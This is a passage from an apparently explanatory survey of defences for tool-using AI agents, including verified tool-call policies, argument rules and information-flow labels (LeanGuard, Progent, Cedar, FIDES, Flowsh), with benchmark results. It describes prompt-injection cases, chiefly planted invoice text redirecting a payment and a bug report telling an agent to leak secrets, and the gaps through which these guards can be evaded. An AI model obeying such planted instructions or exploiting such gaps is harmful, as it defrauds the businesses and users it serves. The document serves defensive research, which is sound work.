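where $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. At least one permit and every requirement must hold, no forbid may hold, and the evaluation must finish without an error. The error condition matters when data is missing. If an invoice has no status, a careless program would find that the status is not "disputed" and let the payment through. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses.

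LeanGuard's rules can test a call's schema, the current state of the records and the order of earlier events. Three operators express order. PREVIOUS tests the last relevant event, ONCE tests whether something has ever happened, and SINCE tests whether a condition has held continuously from some event until now. For invoice 4417, ONCE could require that an employee approved it, and SINCE could require that nobody has disputed it after the approval. Each operator can be limited to one customer or record, so approval of another invoice doesn't count. LeanGuard also ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the records, and lets the agent use each confirmation only once.

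Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of a policy separately from the program that evaluates the rules, using temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about the order of events. They then used Lean to prove that, for every policy and every possible history, the program allows a call only if the call satisfies that definition. Lean's proof checker verifies this once, when the policy is built, so individual calls need no proof.

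The proof does not establish that the policy is right. If the company meant to set a limit of €1,000 and wrote €10,000, LeanGuard will enforce €10,000. The guarantee also assumes that the guard receives accurate data about the records and that every consequential call passes through it. The proof also does not cover how a conversation is turned into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and an audit found cases where it had recorded consent incorrectly, such as an approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

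### Results with and without the guard

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. τ²-bench consists of customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, each with a written policy. DTap tests whether agents resist prompt injection, and the study covered seven of its fields, including medicine, finance and travel. The table compares unguarded agents with guarded agents that received an explanation after each refusal.

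| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| DTap, telecom only: indirect attacks that succeeded | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| DTap, telecom only: ordinary tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

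No forbidden calls ran because the same policy defined which calls were forbidden and decided which could run. The effect on task completion is the more informative result on τ²-bench. When the agent received an explanation for a blocked call, the drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant, although success in the shop tasks fell by 7.9 points. When the agent received only a notice that the call had not run, overall completion fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

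On DTap, the indirect attacks are the closest match to a dishonest supplier. The guard caused a large loss of ordinary tasks because Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change it, so any task that needed a booking, a trade or an email failed. Of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that succeeded only without the guard, 992 failed because the guard blocked a patient registration, and 810 because the agent lacked authority for some other change. The same configuration makes the protection look stronger than it would be for an agent allowed to schedule payments. Telecom is a fairer test because its ordinary tasks rarely required changes.

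LeanGuard also blocks any call whose effects it can't model. In the DTap runs it blocked 5,792 such calls, including 2,728 general shell commands, which text-based guards can also misjudge. It blocked stock-market orders without a price because their cost isn't known in advance. Blocking these calls is the safe choice, but it makes this kind of guard a poor fit for a coding agent that works mostly in a shell. It wouldn't limit the accounts agent, which has only three narrow tools.

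### Rules on arguments in Progent and Cedar

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard whose policies restrict which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as an exact value, a range, a maximum array length or a text pattern. The guard applies forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. Developers write the policies in JSON Schema, which most models can produce reliably. For the accounts agent, a rule could allow `get_invoice` only for invoice 4417 and `schedule_payment` only up to the approved amount.

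These conditions can check the call but not the company's records. A Progent rule can include the supplier's account number as a fixed value, but it can't check whether the invoice has been paid since the rule was written. Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on τ²-bench with policies written by their largest Qwen model. With Progent, a call that broke the Lean policy took effect in 2.6% of runs, compared with 2.0% without a guard, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 41 calls involved, 23 broke a rule about order and 13 a rule about state. The comparison favours LeanGuard, whose policy was reviewed by hand and also used as the standard for judging the others, but it does show that limits on arguments can't replace checks on state.

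AWS offers a commercial version of the same approach. Its AgentCore platform sends an agent's tool calls through a gateway, which checks each one against rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies. The feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. The gateway blocks tool calls by default, and a forbid rule overrides a permit. The gateway also hides from the agent any tool the policy would never allow.

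A Cedar rule in AgentCore can use the caller's identity and the arguments of the call. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, ordinary rules have no other context, so a rule can't look up the status of an invoice or search a log of earlier approvals. But because Cedar has no loops or stored state, its rules are quick to evaluate and a program can analyse all of them mathematically. A company using AgentCore could therefore put checks on the schema, the range and the employee's identity in Cedar, and the remaining checks inside `schedule_payment`. AWS warns that checks scattered across many tools become hard to audit, but that matters little for an agent with one payment tool. AWS previewed further rule checks for agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

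### Many refused calls are ordinary mistakes

A policy stops wrong calls whether or not an attacker caused them, and agents make many mistakes without being attacked. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in fields such as customer service, email and finance. The best combination of model and agent framework handled 74.8% of them correctly. The tools worked normally in 398 scenarios. The other 182 contained a complication, but only one of the five kinds was prompt injection, and the others included error messages and incomplete data. Most of the failures were therefore probably mistakes made without an attack.

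The most common error was skipping a necessary tool call, which accounted for 36% to 57% of failures, depending on the model and framework. Repeated calls made up 20% to 32%, calls to the wrong tool 13% to 25%, and invalid or missing arguments 5% to 17%. A policy can block a call that depends on a skipped one, though it can't force the agent to make the skipped call. In one of Naik and colleagues' examples, an agent creates a calendar event without checking for conflicts. An ordering rule would block that call until the agent had checked.

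Naik and colleagues also added three checks before each tool call, for bad arguments, skipped tools and irrelevant calls. The checks return feedback, and the agent can try again up to twice. With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of 429 successful ones. This is indirect evidence for fixed policies, because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried out the checks. The same model also helped create the scenarios and judged the results.

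The breakdown of LeanGuard's refusals on τ²-bench is more direct, since that benchmark tests customer service rather than resistance to attacks. Across both guarded set-ups, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, including 338 that tried to change something without the customer's confirmation and 268 that tried to use someone else's record. In another 534 cases, the agent called a tool it had no permission to use, almost always one on the customer's phone. A further 411 calls came too early or repeated a step, though 164 of these broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's policy.

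Counting logged refusals is therefore a poor way to count attacks, and how the agent recovers from a refusal matters as much as the refusal. In the τ²-bench runs, agents that received the failed rule and a hint made 719 blocked calls, compared with 983 for agents that received only a refusal. The agents given the rule and hint later completed 9.1% of the refused actions properly, compared with 5.5% for the others.

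Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable. It found one, with a proof, for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of an argument's value. The change was usually to send a refund to the original payment method. They ran this search only after the experiments, so the agents never used the corrections. Correcting the accounts agent's first call this way would be a mistake, because replacing the fraudster's account number with the registered one would make the right payment but hide the attempted fraud from the employee.

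### Who writes the policy

A developer can't settle the payment rule alone. The accounts department has to make decisions such as the maximum amount and who may approve an invoice, and someone has to turn those decisions into rules. For τ²-bench, a language model drafted the Lean policies from the written ones, and Sankar and colleagues corrected them by hand and kept them fixed during the tests. The corrected policies had 45 rules in 583 lines, for 43 tools.

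AWS lets an administrator describe a rule in plain English, and a model translates the rule into Cedar. A program then checks that the rule refers to real tools and arguments, and looks for logical errors. It can detect a rule that no request could satisfy, such as one that requires a customer to have gold and platinum status at once. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an administrator adds a condition to an exception, which looks stricter but allows more orders. This analysis cannot detect a rule that is logically sound but has the wrong limit.

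Progent goes further and has a model write a new policy for each task. This is convenient for a general assistant, whose tasks no developer could list in advance, but it gives an attacker a new target. If the model drafts the policy after reading an invoice, text in `notes` could persuade it to allow a payment to another account. Shi and colleagues therefore have the model write the initial policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions alone. (Poisoned tool descriptions could still influence it.)

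Later updates do use tool results, so a separate program checks them. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows. The program accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

To check a policy update, a solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Updates that only narrow the agent's permissions do not. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions.

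On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. The tests ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, with every policy expansion approved automatically to imitate a careless user. The initial policy, which is based on the user's request, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% by itself, so most of the protection came from that policy and not from later updates. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

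*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that handwritten Progent policies are prone to error, and that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen a policy. The solver addresses the second problem as long as someone reviews the expansions properly. But an update that narrows a policy can also be harmful. Suppose the initial policy lets the agent pay invoice 4417 to any account. After reading the PDF, the model proposes to allow only the account number printed there. The solver would accept this automatically because it removes permissions, and the policy would then allow the fraudulent payment and block the correct one. The update gives the attacker no new permission, because the initial policy was already too broad. The initial policy should take the account number from the supplier register.

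### What these rules miss

A rule about the form of a value can't tell where the value came from. The integer 184000 is the same whether the agent took it from an employee's approval or from a sentence in `notes`. The payment rule avoids this problem by comparing each value with a trusted record, but many values have no such record. If the agent also scheduled deliveries, any free slot would pass, even one that a supplier had chosen to inconvenience a rival. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to prefer one product over another. (Rules based on a value's origin can address some of these cases.)

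A policy can also check little about free text. For `send_email`, the program can check the recipient and the length of the message, but not whether the message reveals a rival's prices. AgentCore can include a text filter's score in a Cedar rule, but the rule then has the weaknesses of text filters. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, found that the filter checks only the field that the rule names. In one set-up, it blocked the same violent sentence in Japanese in three of four attempts. A policy on tool calls doesn't cover the agent's final answer either. In all 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the agent changed no records, and the harm was in what it told the user, such as a false bill amount.

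The third weakness is that people forget to write some of the rules. Advocates of default denial have a good reply: if a guard refuses everything that no rule allows, a forgotten permit leads to a failed task instead of a successful attack, and the company will notice the failure and can add the permit. How many ordinary tasks fail depends on how well the permissions suit the work. In the DTap results, the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% when the policy permitted no changes, but the drop can be close to zero when the permissions fit, as in telecom.

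Default denial protects against missing permits but not missing requirements. If the developer permits `schedule_payment` and forgets to require a check that the invoice is unpaid, the policy will allow a second payment. LeanGuard's policies had gaps of this kind. A language model that reviewed the τ²-bench runs flagged 6.5% of them with the guard, down from 9.7% without it. Some of the flags on guarded runs were the reviewing model's errors, but others involved requirements that nobody had put in the Lean policy, such as a limit on the total amount of mobile data a customer could add.

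A broad permit can also cancel default denial. In Jinno's test, the gateway at first blocked even harmless requests because no rule allowed them. Jinno then added a rule that permitted every action, so only the text filter could still block anything. This was reasonable for demonstrating the filter, but in a real system it would remove the protection against forgotten rules. AgentCore can log decisions without enforcing them, which is a safer way to find missing permits. The company could run the accounts agent with enforcement off on a test copy of its records, see which ordinary payments the policy would refuse, and add a narrow permit for each before turning enforcement on.

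## Information-flow control for agents

Information-flow control lets a policy depend on where a value came from, not just on its type and range. A program labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything the agent derives from it (taint tracking), and checks the labels before each tool call. The model still proposes the calls but can't change the labels, so an instruction in an invoice can't make the invoice trusted.

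### Labels, flows and joins

Dorothy Denning gave this idea its standard mathematical form in 1976. Her model has a set of security classes (the labels), a relation that defines which classes may flow into which, and an operator that gives the class of combined data. The labels form a lattice, so any two of them have a join, which is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. In the usual notation, $A \sqsubseteq B$ means that data labelled $A$ may flow to a place labelled $B$, and $A \sqcup B$ is the join.

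For integrity, the simplest lattice has two labels, trusted (**T**) and untrusted (**U**), with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. For confidentiality, the labels are public (**L**, for low) and private (**H**, for high), with L ⊑ H. The joins are

$$T \sqcup U = U, \qquad L \sqcup H = H,$$

so one untrusted sentence makes a whole summary untrusted, and one private figure makes it private. *SPA* (2026) traces the confidentiality rule to an older model by Bell and LaPadula, and the integrity rule to one by Biba.

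An agent needs both integrity and confidentiality labels, so each piece of data carries a pair. A public product review is (U, L), meaning untrusted and low confidentiality, and an employee's confidential memo is (T, H), meaning trusted and high confidentiality. Data with either label may not flow into a place meant for the other, and a text that draws on both is (U, H), the most restrictive label.

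Two levels of confidentiality are too coarse for a company with many suppliers. Costa and colleagues therefore also use sets of permitted readers, for which the join is the intersection. If staff and supplier A may read one document, and staff and supplier B may read another, then

$$\{\text{staff}, A\} \sqcup \{\text{staff}, B\} = \{\text{staff}\}.$$

An email that draws on both documents may go to neither supplier. This holds even if both suppliers are on the destination allowlist and the agent paraphrases the documents. (Integrity labels can list possible writers in the same way, and their join is the union.)

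The same rule prevents leaks that nobody intended. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but has no right to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could reply to him without approval.

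### Non-interference and explicit secrecy

Non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, is the strongest guarantee a designer could ask for. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. For the accounts agent, this would mean that private data doesn't affect anything a supplier can see.

Let $d$ be the state of all the records before a run, and let $R(d)$ be their state afterwards. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if two states agree on everything public. Non-interference requires that

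$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; R(d_1) =_L R(d_2).$$

Costa and colleagues show that taint tracking can enforce a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take one particular run, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the steps in that run on any set of records. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

Here the same steps apply to both states. The property rules out steps that copy private data to a public place, but it does not cover why the agent chose the steps it took.

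A short program passes this weaker test and fails the stronger one:

```
if rival_bid < 10000:
    send_email(supplier, "We have received your invoice.")
```

Suppose the rival's bid is €9,000 in one of two otherwise identical states and €12,000 in the other. The run from the first state sends a fixed sentence. Replaying that step from the second state would send the same sentence, so explicit secrecy holds. But non-interference fails, because running the whole program from the second state sends nothing. The supplier can therefore tell whether the bid is below €10,000, which is an implicit flow.

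Conservative labels catch some implicit flows. If a model writes the sentence after reading the bid, the program labels the sentence private, even though it contains nothing about the bid. But the confidentiality rule that Costa and colleagues describe checks the label of the data in the message, so the fact that the agent made a call can still reveal private information when all the arguments are public. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the size of network packets.

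Costa and colleagues accept this because full non-interference would be too restrictive. It would essentially forbid any tool that can write to a public place once the agent has called one that may read private data. The accounts agent, for example, couldn't email a supplier after searching the mailbox. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, make the same trade-off. A company concerned about the remaining signals can limit the number of tool calls or fix their order.

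### The invoice record in FIDES

Costa and colleagues built the FIDES agent design on these ideas in 2025. Each node of a JSON result can carry a metadata field with a label that applies to that node and everything below it, so a developer can label a whole record once, label every field separately, or do something in between. Wrapper functions around the tools add the labels as the data arrives.

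A careful developer would label the invoice record according to who writes each field.

| Field | Integrity | What the main model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier_id` | trusted | the number |
| `amount_cents` | untrusted | a variable name |
| `iban` | untrusted | a variable name |
| `status` | trusted | the value, e.g. "approved" |
| `line_items` | untrusted | a variable name |
| `notes` | untrusted | a variable name |
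| `attachment` | untrusted | a variable name |

A payment then goes through these steps:

1. The conversation starts with the system message and the employee's request, both labelled trusted and public. The context label, which covers everything the model has read so far, is the join of the two and so also trusted and public.
2. The model requests `get_invoice`. Reading an invoice changes nothing, so FIDES runs the call.
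3. FIDES works through the result from the outermost object inwards. Wherever it finds a node with a more restrictive label than the context, it stores the value in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The context stays trusted, because the model has read nothing that the supplier wrote.
4. The model requests `schedule_payment` with the names of the variables that hold the amount and the account number. FIDES replaces the names with the stored values, and each value keeps its own label.
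5. FIDES checks the call against the policy for that tool.

At the last step, the call is trusted because the model chose it in a trusted context, but the amount and the account number are untrusted. The general rule for consequential actions requires the call and all its arguments to be trusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. To get the payment through, the agent would have to take the account number from the supplier register and the amount from the employee's approval, the same trusted records that an ordinary payment policy would use.

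For their tests, however, Costa and colleagues relaxed the rule. Their version for payment tools checks the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. Under that version, FIDES would let the agent pay whatever account the invoice listed, including a fraudster's. The attacker couldn't make the agent start a payment, but could redirect one the employee had requested. A company that adopts FIDES for payments should therefore use the stricter rule.

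The other basic rule, which covers disclosure, lets a tool send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. This limits what an injection can achieve, but by itself doesn't stop the injection from influencing the agent. In the tests, the rule also blocked messages with untrusted links, because a link can carry data out.

FIDES builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern but hides less from the model. It replaces a value with a variable only when the value would make the context label more restrictive, so the model can still read `status` directly. In the tests, only integrity labels triggered hiding, and policies alone handled confidentiality. The model can also request a variable's value. If it reads `notes` this way, the context becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks any payment the model requests from then on. CaMeL, Google DeepMind's design, doesn't offer this option because its plan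 can't depend on what the tools return.

### Declassification and endorsement

Joining labels only adds restrictions, so nearly every useful agent needs deliberate exceptions, such as declassification, which releases private data to someone its label excludes, and endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted.

The `send_email` policy in the FIDES tests allows a message if every recipient may read the contents, or if the model's context was trusted when it generated the call. Security researchers call the second condition robust declassification because an attacker can't trigger it. For example, an employee can have the agent send a confidential price to a supplier, but an attacker can't do the same by planting an instruction in an invoice. This condition relies on the model to interpret the employee's request correctly, since a model can leak data by mistake even when every input is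 trusted. A stricter policy requires both conditions.

For endorsement, FIDES can add a type to each label. The types form a lattice of their own,

$$\text{boolean} \sqsubseteq \text{enum} \sqsubseteq \text{string},$$

ordered by how much information a value of each type can carry. A label is then a pair such as ((U, L), boolean). The quarantined model answers a question about untrusted data, constrained decoding restricts the answer to the requested type, and FIDES records that type in the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted boolean in a context that leads to a consequential action, while still refusing an untrusted string.

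Suppose the accounts agent has to check whether the PDF mentions a purchase order. The quarantined model reads the PDF and answers yes or no. The main model can still schedule the payment after reading this one-bit answer, but not after reading the PDF itself.

Costa and colleagues justify the exception by saying that a boolean is unlikely to lead to an injection. This is convincing for injected commands, but a false "yes" could still lead the agent to release a payment. The developer should therefore decide which questions may have an endorsed answer, as well as which data types may be endorsed.

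The type label also doesn't show how many answers a context contains. In any lattice, the join of a label with itself is the same label, so a context with thirty untrusted booleans has the type boolean, just like a context with one. An application that relies on each answer being small has to limit the number of answers separately.

### Tasks that depend on the data

How much an agent loses under these rules depends mainly on whether its next action depends on untrusted data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, with one final reply, solves it whatever the records contain. If $D$ is the set of possible starting states and $S_t(d)$ is the set of sequences that solve task $t$ from state $d$, the condition is

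$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S_t(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

Calls to the main model don't count as part of a sequence, and the tool calls and the reply can contain variable names. "Forward the PDF on invoice 4417 to the auditor" is therefore data-independent, although the agent never reads the PDF. "Send the auditor a summary of the PDF" is also data-independent if the quarantined model writes the summary and the main model passes it on without reading it.

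The task "Pay the invoice unless the PDF mentions a late delivery" is data-dependent: the correct action depends on the PDF's contents, so the main model needs some information from it. The model can read the text and lose permission to schedule payments, rely on an exception such as an endorsed boolean, or ask a person.

### The 2025 AgentDojo tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals, which cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired every task with every attacker goal in the same setting and used an attack text written as if the attacker knew the agent's tools. They ran the attack tests on GPT-4o and also measured performance on ordinary tasks with o1, an early reasoning model. Both models are now old.

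Without policies, the basic agent carried out 152 real injections. FIDES with its policies switched off carried out 21, because nothing stopped the model from revealing an untrusted variable and then acting on it. A simpler version that could never reveal variables carried out none. With the policies switched on, no injection succeeded against any of the three agents.

These counts come after a manual review. AgentDojo's own checks had reported up to 20 successful attacks on an agent with policies. Some were calls that the policy had blocked. Others were actions that the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. The rest changed only the text of the agent's reply, for example by making it recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES doesn't try to prevent this last kind, although the text keeps its untrusted label and an application could show that label to the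 user. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the chosen policies, though some attacks still influenced the agent's replies.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack. "Policies only" is the basic agent with labels and policy checks but no variables.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no protection | GPT-4o, policies only | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, no protection | o1, policies only | o1, FIDES |
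|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables clearly helped in every setting except travel. The travel policies allowed many tools in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked, so the basic agent lost few tasks to them. GPT-4o also often made mistakes with the variables there. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES raised the task completion rate over policies alone by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 points with o1.

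With policy checks on, FIDES still had a task completion rate about 23 points below the unprotected agent's. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with o1 completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, but that comparison had policy checks off for both agents.

The mix of tasks explains much of the loss. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. An agent that completed every data-independent banking task, and no others, would score about 56% in banking, which is what FIDES reached with o1. A better model could therefore raise the office and travel scores considerably, but do little for banking under the same policies. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, which is close to what an accounts agent does with an invoice.

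### Gaps in the tests

The tests left out constrained decoding because Costa and colleagues found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The tests therefore provide no evidence about the type lattice, including how many data-dependent tasks a one-bit exception would recover or how often an attacker could misuse one.

Labelling also went only one level deep, so a dictionary inside another dictionary received a single label for all its fields. In the invoice record, each entry in `line_items` would have one label, and the agent couldn't treat a product code from the buyer's catalogue differently from the supplier's description beside it. This makes the agent less useful but not less safe, as long as the label is at least as restrictive as every field needs.

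The choice of untrusted fields leaves a more serious gap. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if at least one AgentDojo injection targeted it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a real attacker can use other fields. For example, amounts and dates could count as trusted even when an outsider chose them.

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o received the amounts and dates, while FIDES hid the subject lines. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading any subject line. The policy allowed the change because the context still counted as trusted, even though the other party to a transaction may have chosen its amount. If the accounts application also labelled amounts as trusted, a supplier could influence the agent through `amount_cents` without making the context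 untrusted. The guarantee depends on correct labels, and the tests didn't examine what happens when a label is wrong.

### Fewer requests for approval

Comparing FIDES with an agent that never asks permission may also be unfair, since many real products ask a person before each consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposed counting these requests. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call would break a policy, so labels can reduce the work of approving actions as well as limit what the agent does.

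PRUDENTIA is an agent that extends FIDES. Its model is given the labels and the policies, so it can take them into account when planning. Its instructions tell it to explain, before it reveals an untrusted variable, why this is necessary and which calls will follow. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

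The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The number of approvals is the total for all the tasks the agent completed, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Completed without approval | Completed with approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and policies only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

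PRUDENTIA completed slightly more tasks on its own than the agent without labels did with 52 approvals, but it costs more to run. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 3.9 cents with PRUDENTIA, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 0.4 cents with policies alone, although Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

Their count assumes that people approve and endorse correctly, but endorsing correctly is hard. An employee who endorses the PDF on an invoice also endorses any hidden text in it, which the model can read and the employee can't. The agent can then schedule payments without another check. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification of whole documents because the right decision depends heavily on the situation, and preferred to ask about each call. The same reasoning seems to apply to documents from suppliers. For the accounts agent, approving each payment is safer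 than endorsing an invoice.

Newer models also make AgentDojo a weaker test of such designs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared its system with CaMeL on the benchmark's 105 Slack attacks. Every model resisted all 105, even with policy enforcement switched off, so a perfect score no longer shows that the policies work. The paper's system relaxes the Dual LLM pattern by letting a model that has read untrusted data call tools, as long as the labels permit each call.

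### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework on 20 May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. One report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but the result is labeled private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or refers it to a person.

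A developer has to label the tools that supply data and state what each sink accepts. For the accounts agent, `schedule_payment` would refuse an untrusted context. The obvious risk is that the developer forgets a label. According to the May announcement, the framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation now gives untrusted and public as the default for tool results, and describes this as failing closed. That is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. If the developer forgot to label the mailbox tool, the framework would treat the company's emails as public and let the agent send them out. The documentation also describes a mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, which a developer could use to look for such mistakes before turning on blocking.

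Labels also have to stay attached to data as it moves between an agent and tools from other companies. Microsoft proposes sending them in the metadata fields of MCP messages, with a path that identifies the JSON node each label covers. A label applies to everything inside its node and to any container of that node that has no label of its own, so one untrusted `notes` field would make a whole invoice untrusted if the invoice were otherwise unlabelled.

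A server can send a policy along with each tool. In Microsoft's example for a chat tool, the program allows a message if the agent wrote it in a trusted context. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's current members and allows the message if all of them may read the contents. If not, it asks a person and names the users who would gain access.

GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results, and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot has experimental support for enforcing them, though not yet for all tools. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation of the server's label package, states that the package only defines the labels and that a separate service enforces them. An agent that ignores the labels therefore gets no protection. The labels are simple. Content from a public repository is labelled untrusted and public, and content from a private one is labelled trusted and private.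 If an employee copied a supplier's message into a private repository, the message would count as trusted.

### Labels for shell commands

Many agents work mainly through a shell, where a program can't reliably tell from a command's text which files it will read or change. In November 2026, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, extended information-flow control to this case. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records every file it opens and every server it contacts. If $F$ is the set of files and $E$ the set of servers, the label of the command is

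$$\ell_{\text{command}} = \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{f \in F} \ell(f) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{e \in E} \ell(e).$$

If a command contains variables, Flowsh also takes their labels into account. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows it or asks the user. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can recall data once it is sent. Labels stay attached to files, so an untrusted invoice saved in one conversation is still untrusted in a later one.

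Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office-style tasks of their own and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for shell work, running each task three times. They also built 19 attacks on the office-style tasks. Once the attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. Testing this worst case measures the defence separately from the model's own resistance, which AgentDojo can no longer do well.

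| Set-up | Office-style tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sandbox, perfect approver | 96.1% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Flowsh, perfect approver | 88.2% | 67.8% | 0% |
| Unrestricted sandbox, no approver | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Flowsh, no approver | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

With an approver, Flowsh asked for permission 1.2 times per completed office-style task, compared with 6.7 times for the unrestricted sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, it asked 0.4 times instead of 9.7. These tests used a perfect approver, which denied every call the attack had influenced. But real users approve about 93% of the permission requests in Anthropic's coding tool and pay less attention as requests accumulate, according to an Anthropic report cited by Kim and colleagues. Asking less often should help with this, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people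 make better decisions with Flowsh.

Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that combined untrusted data with public data, but only six of the 27 that involved both untrusted and private data. The accounts agent's tasks would often fall in this last group, because it reads suppliers' invoices and the company's mailbox. Information-flow control can reduce the number of approvals such an agent needs but probably can't eliminate them.

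Flowsh took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds per command in a separate speed test, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the unrestricted sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

Some of the unnecessary refusals come from coarse tracking. Flowsh gives everything a command produces the same label, even if a private file had no effect on a particular output. It also counts a file as read if the command only opens it. FIDES similarly labels each response from the language model with the join of all the labels in the conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open problem with the approach, because a model processes text from many sources as a single stream and it is unclear which parts to label and track separately. Once the model reads one harmless line of `notes`, FIDES treats everything the model then writes as untrusted, including an account number copied correctly from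 the supplier register.

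## Following influence through the language model

Taint tracking works well in ordinary programs because a computer can follow each value from one instruction to the next. TaintDroid, a 2010 privacy monitor for smartphones, followed values through an app's variables, so if an app copied a phone number into a new variable, the number's label went with it. Taint tracking can't follow text through a language model in this way, because the model produces its output from everything in its context and may quote, summarise, translate or merely act on what it has read.

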